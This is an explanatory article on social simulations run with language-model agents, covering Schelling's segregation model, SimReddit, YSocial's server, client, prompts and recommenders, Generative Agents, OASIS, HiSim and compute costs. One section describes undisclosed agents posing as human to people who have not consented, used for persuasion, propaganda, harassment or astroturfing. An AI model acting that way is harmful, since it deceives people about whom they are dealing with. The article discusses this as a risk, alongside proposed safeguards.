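# Social simulation with language-model agents: how YSocial and similar platforms work, what they show, and the risks when agents meet real people

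## What is a social simulation with language-model agents?

A social simulation is a computer program in which many simulated people interact while a researcher observes the group's behavior. In the newest kind, a large language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, generates each simulated person's choices and words. Many of these simulations imitate a social media platform, with profiles, followers, a feed and replies. Researchers use them to study how opinions, hostility and attention spread, and to test changes to a platform without involving its real users. The simulated users are called agents, and the software that runs them and the imitation platform is called a simulator.

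*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) defines these simulations as ones in which individual human-like agents generate behaviour, interact in a shared environment and produce a collective outcome. This excludes the simpler practice of asking a language model the same survey question a thousand times, each time with a different description of the respondent, because those respondents never interact.

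### Agent-based models and Schelling's board

Agent-based modeling, the underlying method, is about fifty years older than the language models. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) divides an agent-based model into agents, an environment and the interactions between them. The researcher writes rules only for the individual agents, then runs the model to see what the group does.

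The standard example can be run without a computer. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) scattered 138 counters of two colours at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving about a third of the squares empty. Every counter followed one rule: if fewer than half of its neighbours on the eight surrounding squares shared its colour, it moved to the nearest empty square where at least half did. At the start, 43 counters had to move. Schelling moved them one at a time, by hand, then moved any counters that the earlier moves had left with too few neighbours of their own colour, and continued until no counter had to move.

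On the random board, about half of a counter's neighbours, on average, were its own colour (53 per cent for one colour, 46 for the other). When the moving stopped, the shares were about 83 and 80 per cent. The number of counters with no neighbour of the other colour had risen from 13 to 54, and working through the same starting board in a different order produced an even sharper separation. The rule does not require this separation, since an alternating checkerboard would have satisfied every counter. The moves do not lead to a checkerboard because each one also affects other counters. A counter that moves leaves its old neighbours of the same colour with one fewer neighbour like them, and it makes the squares next to its new position a little less acceptable to the other colour. Modellers call the result an emergent pattern, meaning a regularity of the group that arises from interaction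 and that nobody wrote into the individuals' instructions.

The results of Schelling's model depended a good deal on the threshold, the minimum share of a counter's neighbours that had to match it. Like neighbours outnumbered unlike ones by less than 1.5 to one when the threshold was about a third, and by four to one or more when it was a half.

*Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) notes that Schelling's model shows that preferences alone *could* segregate a city, not that they do. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, object that the model seemed to make segregation the natural product of mutual dislike, and so pushed aside structural racism, white flight and redlining (the practice of denying loans to whole districts). This objection fits the model's reputation better than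 it fits Schelling's paper, which deliberately set aside organised discrimination and economic sorting, and granted that individual choice might rank only third among the causes. The model can also produce segregation without dislike. In one variant, the rule for moving counters ignored the other colour and required only three counters of the same colour nearby, and the colours separated about as much.

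### Two old complaints

Agent-based models spread through the 1990s and early 2000s, but from about 2010 they lost ground to the analysis of large digital datasets. Larooij and Törnberg trace the decline to two complaints. The first is that the simulated people are too simple. An agent that follows a few "if-then" statements has no memories or beliefs and tells no stories, and many social scientists doubted that it could represent a person.

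The other complaint is that modellers rarely checked their models against data, and often chose rules because they seemed sensible. A model with many adjustable settings can match almost any pattern. Even a good match does not show that the model has the right mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Attempts to replicate published models almost always failed, and some findings turned out to be the results of software bugs.

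Language models offer a remedy for the first complaint. It is much less clear whether they help with the second. Larooij and Törnberg expect them to make it worse, because a network with billions of parameters can't be read the way Schelling's rule can, and nobody can trace why it gave a particular answer.

### From rules to prompts

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that takes in text, called a prompt, and produces text in reply. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, explains the mechanism for researchers. The model works on tokens, which are often whole words. Given all the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The study found that", it might give "participants" a probability of 8 per cent and "women" 6 per cent. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. The choice is usually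 partly random, so the same prompt can produce different replies.

The model's context window also limits the length of a prompt. The model has no information beyond the prompt and what its parameters retain from training, so an agent can take account of yesterday's quarrel only if the simulator includes it in today's prompt.

A researcher makes a language model act as a particular user by putting a persona in its prompt. The persona is a description of the user that the model is told to act out, and may include traits such as age, politics, interests and personality. One model can play a thousand users if each has its own persona. The model behind an agent, such as Llama or Mistral, is called its base model.

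In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) replaced a rule with a prompt for a single agent in Schelling's model. The other agents compare colour codes, but this one receives a sentence from each neighbour, "Sky is beautiful" from the blue ones and "Fire is beautiful" from the red. It also receives a persona that likes only blue or only red. The language model must then call one function for each similar neighbour and another for each different one, after which Schelling's rule runs as before.

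The board behaved just as it had without the language model, with the share of contented agents rising from about 65 per cent to nearly 100 per cent within 60 steps. But only one of roughly 320 agents used the language model, and it was unlikely to change much, so the result is weak evidence of how a board full of such agents would behave. Twenty runs took 8,917 seconds with the language model, compared with about 2 seconds with the fixed rule. In preliminary trials, the two smallest base models made mistakes or got stuck. The smallest, playing a blue agent, counted "The sky is beautiful" as a message from someone different.

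Agents on a simulated platform exchange written posts, which can contain arguments or insults and which other agents can answer, whereas a message in older models of opinion is typically a number. In a typical turn, the simulator activates an agent, selects some posts for it, and writes a prompt that contains the agent's persona, the posts and a list of permitted actions. The language model returns an action and, where one is needed, a text. The simulator records both, and the new text may then appear in another agent's prompt. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), for example, the feed starts from real Twitter/X posts, the agents' age, gender and education follow real demographic distributions, and each agent can like, comment, repost or follow.

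The recommender is the algorithm that decides which posts or accounts each user sees. *Y Social* (Rossetti, Stella and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the simulator YSocial, describes how recommenders on real platforms direct vast audiences towards trending topics, influencers and conversations that match users' existing leanings. Outsiders cannot inspect a real platform's recommender, but in a simulator the researcher chooses it and can swap it for another.

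### A forum full of generated users

In an early demonstration, *Social Simulacra*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2022) built SimReddit, a tool for people planning a new community on Reddit. The designer enters the community's purpose, its rules and about ten sample members, each described by a name and a phrase ("a struggling musician and a troll"). GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, extends the ten to a thousand and then writes posts and replies in their names. It can do this because its training text includes a great deal of social media, including the bad behaviour. One generated bully called impressionist painters "a bunch of melancholic idiots". When the prompt included the rule "be kind", the same persona wrote that it did not care for them much but could see why others might.

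Park and colleagues tested SimReddit by using it to regenerate 50 real Reddit communities. They chose communities created after GPT-3 so that the model could not repeat what it had seen in training. They showed people pairs of conversations, one real and one generated, and asked which was real. People chose wrongly 41 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The error rate was 32 per cent when paid human writers had produced the imitations, and 21 per cent when SimReddit's prompt left out the community's purpose and rules. In a separate study, 16 experienced designers and moderators used SimReddit on their own communities, and 15 revised their plans after reading what it generated.

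The 41 per cent measures how plausible a short conversation looks. It is not evidence that a real community with the same rules would develop the same way, and Park and colleagues say they are offering a prototype to think with, not a prediction. SimReddit also lacked likes, shares and a recommender, and its members did not browse, because the tool picked who would speak next. Later systems, including Generative Agents (a simulated village from 2023) and YSocial, added much of what was missing. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) calls models of this type the state of the art in social simulation, but notes that they have trouble reproducing toxic behaviour, which SimReddit's trolls had seemed to produce readily.

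### Why simulate a platform at all

Researchers simulate social media platforms partly because the real ones have become harder to study. The companies control the data, and Rossetti and colleagues observe that access is shrinking even for research, despite laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act. Researchers often get only a limited sample, and they cannot tell from the data how the recommender shaped what people saw.

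Experiments on live platforms also have problems. A company with a huge user base can show two versions of a feature to two groups and compare them, but as Park and colleagues point out, few others can, and the method mostly suits small adjustments after launch. It also exposes people to untested designs, sometimes without their knowledge. Nine of the 16 designers in the SimReddit study thought it ethically wrong to release an untested community and see what happened. Trying a design on a few volunteers avoids that harm but can miss problems such as trolling, which may never arise in a small, friendly group. A deliberate trial on people would be hard to defend for more drastic questions, such as what a feed built to reward hostility would do to a whole population.

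A platform launch or an election campaign happens only once, so nobody can say for certain what a different feed would have done. In a simulator, researchers can also restart the same population with one thing changed, and repeat each version many times to see how much of the difference is due to chance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the characteristic design of such studies, and advises treating the results as hypotheses and pre-tests, to be followed by field experiments. That advice seems right, because researchers control only the agents, and much of the field has examined only lightly how closely agents resemble people.

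### Who else is on the network

The same technique raises different issues depending on whether people are present and what they have agreed to. A closed simulator contains only agents, which can insult and mislead one another without harming anyone. The main danger there is that a researcher, or someone who relies on the research, draws a false conclusion about human beings.

Agents can also share a network with people who have knowingly joined them, such as volunteers in an experiment. The advantage of this mixed population is that some of the behaviour under study is human. The volunteers may know that agents are present without knowing which accounts are agents, so researchers need to be careful about what exactly the volunteers have consented to.

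Finally, agents can act on people who have not agreed to take part. An agent is undisclosed if the people it deals with have not been told it is a machine, whether it is run by a researcher measuring persuasion or by a propagandist. Automated accounts posed as human on social media well before language models, and Rossetti and colleagues note that some spread useful news while others spread misinformation. Language models make such accounts far more fluent. Park and colleagues feared that their own tool could inspire similar tools for harassment, propaganda and astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. They proposed that only vetted designers have access, that a central host log everything the system generates, and that its operators regularly search the web for generated posts that had leaked.

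## How does YSocial work?

YSocial imitates a microblogging site such as X/Twitter, Mastodon or Bluesky, where users publish short posts and follow one another. Giulio Rossetti of Italy's National Research Council developed it with colleagues there and at the universities of Pisa, Trento and Lyon, and released it as open-source software in 2024. Because the code and prompts are public, anyone can check which parts of a simulated debate come from the language model and which the researchers set in advance. The researchers set more in advance than a reader might expect from the preprint's subtitle, "an LLM-powered social media digital twin".

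### Server, client and language model

YSocial consists of three programs that exchange messages. One of them, the server, is the simulated social media platform. It stores users, posts and follower links in a database and offers other programs a fixed set of operations on them. *Modeling Choices*, a page of the developers' documentation, lists the main operations. An agent can publish a post, comment on someone else's, or react with a like or dislike. It can also publish a news article with a remark attached, share an article another agent has published, and follow or unfollow an account. Other operations only fetch material. "Read" returns a selection of posts, "reply" returns posts that mention the agent, and "follow suggestions" returns a shortlist of accounts. A recommender selects what each of these returns.

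Researchers can run the language-model service on their own computer or connect to a remote service. YSocial's *Quick Start* uses Meta's freely downloadable Llama 3.1 as its example.

The client creates the agents, keeps the simulated clock and determines which agent acts next. It then fetches posts from the server, puts them into a prompt, passes the prompt to the language model and sends the result to the server. Several clients with different settings can connect to one server, so two groups of agents can share a platform while seeing differently ranked feeds.

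This division lets researchers replace one program and keep the others. In *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility*, Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) switched off the language model to measure the recommender's effect without any variation from generated text. The posts did not need any content for this. Their client chose each action at random, with a 30 per cent chance of publishing, 50 per cent of commenting and 20 per cent of reacting or sharing. An agent that commented or reacted picked a post from its feed at random. The simulations ran for 60 days with 1,000 agents.

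### One agent, one simulated hour

A simulated day normally has 24 one-hour rounds. Suppose it is eight in the evening in a simulation with 1,000 agents, one of which is a 34-year-old Democrat with a master's degree and an interest in clean energy.

The client first calculates how many agents to activate. The configuration sets an activity rate for each hour of the day, which Rossetti and colleagues fitted to the behaviour of real Bluesky users. In a simulation with 1,000 agents, if the rate for eight o'clock were 5 per cent, the client would activate 50 of them. Any daily rhythm in the results therefore comes from the settings, so a match with Bluesky's busy and quiet hours is not evidence that the agents behave like people.

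Suppose the 34-year-old is among the 50. The client gives each active agent a number of actions for the hour. In the sample configuration in YSocial's *Scenario Design*, that number is between one and three. Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues used YSocial to imitate a technology forum in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025). They allowed up to ten actions, but their formula makes large numbers rare and gives about three agents in four a single action.

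Each instruction to the model begins with the persona. YSocial's *LLM Agents* reproduces the template, which has blanks for age, political leaning, interests, education and the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Psychologists measure these traits on a scale, but YSocial records each as either high or low, which allows 32 personalities. Under the template, the model must not refuse, must stick to the persona without describing it, and must keep every text to 200 characters. It must also act as requested by "the Handler", the developers' name for the part of the software that issues instructions.

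The client then sends the model a short list of actions, and the model replies with one word from the list. If the word is "read", the client requests a feed from the server. The model receives the text of a post and must write YES if it likes the post, NO if it does not, and NEUTRAL otherwise. The client records the answer as a like, a dislike or nothing. It uses a similar prompt to determine whether the agent will follow or unfollow the post's author. If the model picks "comment" instead, it also receives the earlier posts in the conversation, up to a limit of five in the sample configuration.

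Tomašević and colleagues call these agents stateless, meaning that an agent has no memory of its own and works only from what each prompt contains. Only a list of interests, stored in the server's database, carries over from one hour to the next. When an agent engages with a post, the post's topic joins the list, and the agent's later posts draw on its recent topics in proportion to how often it engaged with each. Topics fade if the agent stops engaging with them. The sample configuration uses a window of 336 rounds, or two weeks. An agent's interests can therefore drift from clean energy to immigration over a simulated month without any record of what it read or what it thought about it.

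YSocial can also label each new text. Perspective, a Google service, scores it for toxicity. A program called VADER estimates whether its tone is positive or negative, and a language model lists the emotions it is likely to arouse. The emotion labels call for some caution because the same model may have written the post. When every active agent has used up its actions, the client advances the clock to nine o'clock.

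### What an agent sees

The 2024 version has five content recommenders. Each returns a fixed number of posts, and the researcher can give different agents different ones. In the code they have names such as "ReverseChronoFollowersPopularity", but the rules are simple:

- a random sample of recent posts;
- the newest posts first;
- recent posts in order of popularity;
- recent posts from the accounts an agent follows, with a set share from everyone else;
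- the same mixture of followed accounts and others, in order of popularity.

None of the five rules takes into account what a post is about. A post's popularity is its number of likes plus dislikes, so a post with four likes and nine dislikes ranks above one with twelve likes and no dislikes. Under the popularity rules, a post that annoys its readers rises just as quickly as one that pleases them. This could be a fair imitation of a platform that rewards any kind of engagement, but a researcher studying hostility should know that the feed works this way.

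Posts also expire, and the sample configuration removes them from the feed after 36 rounds, or a day and a half. Morini and colleagues set the limit at 72 hours and showed each agent ten posts at a time. When the recommender used the network, 60 per cent of those posts came from followed accounts.

### Whom an agent follows

An agent can follow someone after reading a post, as described above, or choose from a follow recommender's shortlist. One of the five follow recommenders picks accounts at random. The other four score every candidate using methods from link prediction, the branch of network science that estimates which two members of a network will connect next.

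For an agent *a* and a candidate *x*, n(a) and n(x) are the numbers of contacts each has, and s is the number of contacts they share. In this example, *a* has three contacts, *b*, *c* and *d*. Candidate *e* has two, *b* and *c*. Candidate *g* has six, *d* and five agents *a* is not connected to. The Adamic–Adar rule also depends on how many contacts each shared contact has. Here *b* and *c* have 100 each, and *d* has two, *a* and *g*.

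| Rule | Score of candidate x | Score of e | Score of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | s | 2 | 1 |
| Jaccard | s / (n(a) + n(x) − s) | 2/3 | 1/8 |
| Adamic–Adar | sum of 1 / log n(u) over each shared contact u | 0.43 | 1.44 |
| Preferential attachment | n(a) × n(x) | 6 | 18 |

Common neighbours counts mutual friends, and *e* wins by two to one. Jaccard divides that count by the number of different contacts the pair have between them. This widens the gap, because *g* knows so many people whom *a* does not. With Adamic–Adar the result reverses. Sharing a contact who knows everybody means little, while sharing one who knows only two people suggests a real connection, so *d* alone outweighs *b* and *c* together. (The scores use natural logarithms. If all three contacts were equally well connected, *e* would win again.)

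Preferential attachment also favours *g*, but ignores shared contacts. Since n(a) is the same for every candidate, the rule ranks candidates by how many contacts they have, and *g* would score 18 even if it shared none with *a*. Every agent therefore gets much the same list of popular accounts, which become more popular as agents follow them.

The command-line program documented in YSocial's *YClient* uses this rule by default, and its default feed ranks posts from followed accounts by popularity. Both defaults encourage a few accounts to gain enormous followings, so they at least partly explain any such celebrities that emerge when a researcher uses them. Researchers can also load a ready-made network at the start and bias the suggestions towards accounts with the same political leaning. This bias needs similar care because it tends to produce like-minded clusters whatever the agents write.

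### What the code fixes and what the model decides

The language model generates the agents' posts, comments, likes and dislikes, as well as their decisions to follow an account after reading a post. In these steps the prompt contains both the agent's persona and a piece of content, so a "Republican" agent can dislike a post because of what it contains. The settings and the recommenders determine which agents are active, how often, what they see and which accounts are suggested to them.

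An agent's persona may slightly influence which action it chooses. In the 2024 version, the model has to "select randomly a word" from the menu of actions and write it. The same wording still appears in YSocial's documentation, although the developers describe the prompts there as examples that users can change. This instruction doesn't mention the persona, but the persona comes before the menu, so an extravert might post slightly more often than an introvert. The language model assigns a probability to each word on the menu, as it does for any next word, and those probabilities need not be equal or related to the agent's personality. If agreeable agents commented more than disagreeable ones, it would therefore be hard to say why.

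According to the documentation, the step is meant to avoid fixed probabilities for the actions and make the content more diverse. Later versions, however, reintroduce fixed probabilities before this step. The configuration file gives each action a weight (in the sample, 0.3 for commenting, 0.2 for posting and 0.05 for searching), and the client uses these weights to decide which actions go on the menu. An action with a weight of zero never appears.

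The forum simulation by Tomašević and colleagues shows how strongly the weights can affect what agents do. Every menu offered two of five actions, plus the option of doing nothing. The weights were 40 for reading, 10 for searching, 6 each for commenting and sharing a link, and 0.5 for writing a new post. If the client draws the two actions one after the other in proportion to these weights, reading appears on about nine menus in ten and a new post on about one in forty, so new posts will be rare whatever the model chooses. Tomašević and colleagues chose the weights for posting and commenting to fit the activity of a real forum, which is sensible, but they guessed the weights for reading and searching because the forum's data did not record who had read what.

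The writing prompts also tell agents to "avoid excessive politeness" and say that a comment may be emotional, "even controversial and provocative". The developers had a reason to add this, since commercial language models tend to be polite and agreeable by default, and real social media is often neither. But the level of anger in any one simulation depends partly on this wording, so a researcher who wants to know whether a certain feed makes people angrier would have to compare several feeds under the same prompt.

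### A simulated political debate

Rossetti and colleagues simulated a political debate to show what YSocial could do. In such a simulation, the agents get their news from RSS feeds, which are machine-readable lists of a website's latest stories. YSocial's configuration labels the feeds by subject and political leaning. The researcher chooses which base models the agents use, and the sample configuration lists Llama 3 and Mistral.

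Using the same model for every agent makes differences between agents easier to explain. If a progressive and a conservative agent write differently, the difference must come from their prompts or from chance. The drawback is that any peculiarity of the model appears across the whole population, whereas real people's habits of speech have no single common source.

Rossetti and colleagues used the debate to illustrate the data YSocial generates and the analyses it permits, and did not compare it with a real platform. *TeleTwin* (2026), which builds a simulator of the messaging service Telegram and checks it against real messages, criticises YSocial's case study for lacking this comparison. It grants that the agents produced plausible threads and heavy-tailed activity, meaning that a few agents accounted for a large share of the activity. Neither finding is strong evidence of realism, because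 a language model trained on social media should be able to write a plausible thread, and popularity-based recommenders are known to concentrate attention whether or not the users are realistic.

It is also unclear which platform the debate should have been compared with. YSocial borrows features common to X, Mastodon and Bluesky, but the debate did not reproduce a particular community on any of them. Tomašević and colleagues chose one forum on Voat, a Reddit-like site, as their target, and their simulation matched some of its features but not others.

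### From digital twin to virtual twin

The 2024 preprint called YSocial a "digital twin". In engineering, as *TeleTwin* explains, the term means a virtual replica that supports experiments on its physical counterpart, such as a computer model of one particular jet engine. The journal version, *YSocial* (Rossetti, Stella and colleagues, 2026, *Big Data & Society*), uses "virtual twin" instead. Its abstract defines digital and virtual twins together, as replicas of physical systems, and gives no reason for the change. The new name seems a better fit, because YSocial had no single counterpart. But the abstract still claims "accurate simulations of user interactions", which is more than the 2024 case study could support.

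In late 2024, YSocial consisted of separate server and client programs and a few ready-made scenarios, and users configured it by editing text files. The developers have since added a web interface in which researchers can set up and launch a simulation without writing code. *Y Social Digital Twin*, the guide to the newer software, says that people can also register through this interface and interact with the agents.

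YSocial's *Progress in Motion*, a 2025 release announcement, describes a more varied population. Originally, the hourly rate determined how many agents were active but did not distinguish between them. Now some agents can be far more likely than others to be activated, and individual agents can have consistent habits, such as being active mainly at night. Researchers can take these patterns from real data. This makes the simulated population look more like a real one, where a small minority does most of the posting, but it also means that researchers now set unequal participation as an input, as they already did with the daily rhythm. The release also added a library for analysing results and support for larger databases and faster language-model services.

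YSocial also has new kinds of agent, including news pages, which are automated accounts that publish stories from a particular outlet. They introduce new topics to a population that might otherwise keep discussing the same few. A second model, which can interpret images, writes descriptions of the pictures in news stories so that ordinary agents can discuss them. The developers say they are also working on moderators, recruiters and "instigators", agents with a goal to pursue. Their 2025 plans included importing data from real platforms, which would bring YSocial closer to what engineers mean by a digital twin.

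The YSocial documentation now lists eleven content recommenders, up from the original five. Several of the new ones personalise the feed by favouring posts from users who share the agent's interests or have reacted to posts in a similar way. This matters for research on real platforms because their feeds depend heavily on each user's past behaviour, which the original five recommenders largely did not use.

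Morini and colleagues went a step further and built a recommender that weighs several signals at once, as large platforms do. It first gathers candidates from three sources: new posts by followed accounts, posts popular across the whole platform, and posts liked by users with similar tastes. It then gives each post a score between 0 and 1 by adding up six weighted parts:

- how recent the post is (0.28);
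- whether the agent follows its author (0.25);
- how well the post's topics match the agent's (0.16);
- how often the agent has liked or commented on the author's posts (0.15);
- a discounted version of that same history (0.08);
- how many similar users follow the author (0.08).

A brand-new post by an account the agent follows scores at least 0.53. If the agent has no history with a stranger and no similar users follow that stranger, the stranger's brand-new post scores only 0.44, even when it matches the agent's topics exactly. Morini and colleagues chose the weights themselves and describe their recommenders as deliberately simplified. Real platforms use many more signals, and their weights change over time.

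Two studies that used YSocial may have used quite different simulators. One may have had a random menu, a feed of the newest posts and Llama 3, while the other had weighted menus, a personalised feed and no language model. A result applies to the configuration that produced it, so readers need the version, prompts, recommenders and weights to know what was tested.

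## How do other simulators build their agents, and at what scale?

A stateless agent in YSocial can insult someone and greet them warmly an hour later, unless the thread it is answering contains the insult. A memory would fix this, but it usually means longer prompts and more calls to the language model, and those calls account for most of a simulation's cost. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes large simulations as a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each one, and other simulators have balanced these differently.

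### A village of agents that remember

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, put 25 agents in Smallville, a video-game village with a café, a pharmacy and a college. The base model was the one then behind ChatGPT. Each agent has a memory stream, a growing list of sentences that record what it has done and noticed ("The refrigerator is empty"). The list soon becomes too long for a prompt, and summarising it produced bland answers. The program therefore scores every memory against the current situation and includes only the highest-scoring ones. The score has three parts:

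- Recency is 0.995 to the power of the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory.
- Importance is a rating from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up), which the language model gives when the memory is created.
- Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The program converts both texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and calculates their cosine similarity, which is higher for texts on related subjects.

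The program rescales each part so that the lowest value among the agent's memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds the three results. Suppose someone asks Isabella, who runs the café, about her Valentine's Day party, and she has only three memories. The values here are invented, and the arrows show the rescaling.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
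| Setting out pastries, 1 hour ago | 0.995 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0.2 → 0 | 1.00 |
| Planning the party with Maria, 20 hours ago | 0.905 → 0.77 | 6 → 0.57 | 0.8 → 1 | 2.34 |
| A break-up, 100 hours ago | 0.606 → 0 | 9 → 1 | 0.3 → 0.17 | 1.17 |

The party has the highest score by a wide margin. However, the rescaling can exaggerate small differences. If the memories were one, two and three hours old, their raw recency would be almost identical (0.995, 0.990 and 0.985), yet the newest would still get a full point more than the oldest. Equal weights are one of many options, but *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

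With retrieval alone, the agents were poor at drawing conclusions. When a student agent called Klaus was asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, he chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. Park and colleagues added a step called reflection, which runs whenever the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150. This happened two or three times a day. The language model reads the latest 100 memories and proposes three questions about them. The program retrieves memories relevant to each question, and the model writes general conclusions, citing the memories it used. The conclusions are stored as new memories that later reflections can build on. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

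The agents also plan their days, because an agent that picks the most plausible action at each moment will eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00. The model drafts the day in five to eight blocks, then divides these into hours and finally into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. If the agent notices something that calls for a reaction, the model rewrites the rest of the plan.

Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a party. Over two simulated days the invitation spread to other agents, and five turned up at the right time. They also had 100 people rank the agents' interview answers by how believable they were, and found that observation, reflection and planning each made the answers more believable. Believability is a sensible standard for a game character but a weaker one for social science, because an agent can be believable and still do something that the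 person it represents would not.

Smallville's agents also sometimes missed the relevant memory or embellished a real one. A stateless agent avoids such errors, and its prompt contains all the agent-specific information that shaped a decision. In Smallville, a decision may rest on a reflection about an earlier reflection, which is much harder to trace. *Agentic Large Language Models* also warns that even a variant of the design with only three active agents is demanding to run.

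*The Energy Society* (2026), which introduces a simulator for studying cooperation under survival pressure, describes the full architecture as well suited to an open-ended world like Smallville. A simulated Twitter, where agents can take only a few kinds of action, may need a simpler one. In *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics*, Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues (2026) copied a real Twitter network and gave each agent a memory and attributes such as stubbornness and influence. When they removed these parts one at a time, they found that memory made a difference but the attributes mattered most.

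### A million agents on OASIS

OASIS (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) imitates Twitter/X or Reddit, and its developers have run it with a million agents. An active agent receives its self-description, some posts and a list of possible actions (the software offers 21). The model returns a reason and one or more actions in a single reply, while YSocial would need several calls. Each agent has a modest memory of the posts it has seen, its own actions and the reasons for them. The developers also wrote in the prompt that most of the time agents just want to look at a post, so some of their passivity comes from the instructions.

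The simulation advances in three-minute steps. Each agent has an activation probability for each hour of the day, which the program uses at each step to decide whether to activate the agent. For agents copied from real users, the probability is the user's posting frequency in that hour divided by the most active user's. If a user posted twice between eight and nine and the most active user posted ten times, the first user's agent has a 20 per cent chance of activation at each step in that hour.

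This formula compares users only with others in the same hour. A user who posted once at four in the morning therefore gets a probability of 100 per cent if nobody posted more in that hour. Over several days this could make the simulated nights too busy, although it mattered little in Yang and colleagues' tests of how posts spread, which covered only 150 minutes.

In the simulated version of X, the feed mixes posts from followed accounts, ranked by likes, with posts from strangers. A stranger's post gets the score *R* × *F* × *S*. *R* starts at 1 for a new post and falls as it ages. *S* is the cosine similarity between the post and the agent's profile and recent posts. *F* is 1 for authors with fewer than a thousand followers and 2 for an author with a million, so a celebrity's post needs only half the similarity to score the same as an equally recent post by an unknown author.

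The Reddit version uses a formula that Reddit itself disclosed:

score = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) × t / 45,000

Here u and d are the upvotes and downvotes, and t is the time of posting in seconds from a fixed date. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post with a net 10 upvotes ties with one that has a net 100 but is 12.5 hours older. When downvotes outnumber upvotes, the second term turns negative and the post sinks to the bottom, whereas under YSocial's popularity rule the same downvotes would move it up.

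OASIS separates the agents from the language model to spread the work over many machines. Agents put their requests, each with its own identifier, in a queue, and a manager distributes them as evenly as it can among the graphics processors that run the model. An agent waiting for a slow reply doesn't hold up the others.

The million-agent run took up to a week on 24 high-end A100 processors and covered 60 steps, or three simulated hours. Ordinary agents had a 1 per cent chance of activation at each step, an average of 0.6 activations each over the run. About 55 per cent of them (0.99 to the power of 60) would never have acted. The number of agents therefore describes the size of the network but is a poor guide to how much behaviour the run simulated.

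Almost all of these agents were also invented. Yang and colleagues started with 196 real users who had large followings and had a language model write the rest, drawing traits such as age, personality and profession independently. This keeps the overall proportions of each trait realistic but ignores how traits are related, so it could produce an 18-year-old judge.

### Rules for the quiet majority

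On most platforms a small minority writes most of the posts. *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change* (Mou, Wei and Huang, 2024) uses this to save money. Its simulator, HiSim, reproduces Twitter during protest movements such as #MeToo, with 1,000 agents copied from real users. A language model drives 300 core users, chosen because they were widely retweeted or very active. Each core user has a persona and a memory, with retrieval and reflection borrowed from *Generative Agents*.

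Each of the 700 ordinary users is just a number between −1 (against the movement) and 1 (in favour), which an equation updates. In the simplest version, called bounded confidence, a user moves towards a message only if the message is close enough to the user's view. Suppose the limit is a distance of 0.5 and users move a fifth of the way. A user at 0.2 would move to 0.28 after seeing a message at 0.6, but would ignore a message at 0.9.

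Core users write text, but the equations take numbers, so a second language model labels each text as for or against and a sentiment program estimates its strength. This loses a good deal of information, since a calm but firm post may count as a weak opinion. Ordinary users write nothing, so their language can't be studied, and they have no influence on core users. Mou and colleagues consider that influence slight, but leaving it out seems a serious omission for protest movements, because #MeToo drew much of its force from large numbers of people who weren't famous.

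The hybrid usually followed real opinion better than equations alone. In the #MeToo data, with bounded confidence governing the ordinary users, adding language models raised the correlation between the simulated and real average attitude over time from 0.48 to 0.70. The comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy the hybrid lost by simplifying 700 users, which would require a run with a language model behind all 1,000.

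*GASim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that its newer hybrid cuts costs significantly while still matching real opinion trends. AgentTorch, which Yang and colleagues include in their comparison of simulators, saves calls differently, by querying the model about types of people, such as an age and gender group. This lets it simulate 8.4 million agents, but it treats everyone within a type alike.

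### How many calls does a day take?

The number of model calls is the number of agents multiplied by the number of steps, the chance of activation per step and the calls per activation. OASIS's clock has 480 steps a day. If the activation rates from the million-agent run applied all day, at 10 per cent per step for core users and 1 per cent for ordinary ones, a core user would act on average 48 times a day and an ordinary user about five times. For 10,000 agents at one call per activation, the daily total depends on how many are core users. HiSim's main experiment made 30 per cent of users core, while its tests of larger populations kept 300 core users and added ordinary ones.

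| | 300 core users | 3,000 core users |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for core users | 14,400 | 144,000 |
| Calls for ordinary users | 46,560 | 33,600 |
| Total if everyone uses the model | 60,960 | 177,600 |
| Share saved by the hybrid | 76% | 19% |

The real savings are smaller than the 97 and 70 per cent one would expect from the number of users alone, because the users who keep the language model are also the most active. Labelling reduces the savings further. If every core activation produced a text that needed its own labelling call, the hybrid with 300 core users would make 28,800 calls and save 53 per cent, and the one with 3,000 would make more calls than it saved.

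In Yang and colleagues' test with 10,000 agents, a tenth of them active, one step took 15 minutes on four A100s. At that speed, 60,960 calls would take roughly 15 hours and 14,400 would take about three and a half. If all 10,000 agents acted at every step, the simulated day would take 50 real days. If agents stored five observations in memory per activation and had the model rate each one separately, each activation would need six calls instead of one. That would raise the total from 60,960 to about 366,000 calls per simulated day, before any reflection or planning.

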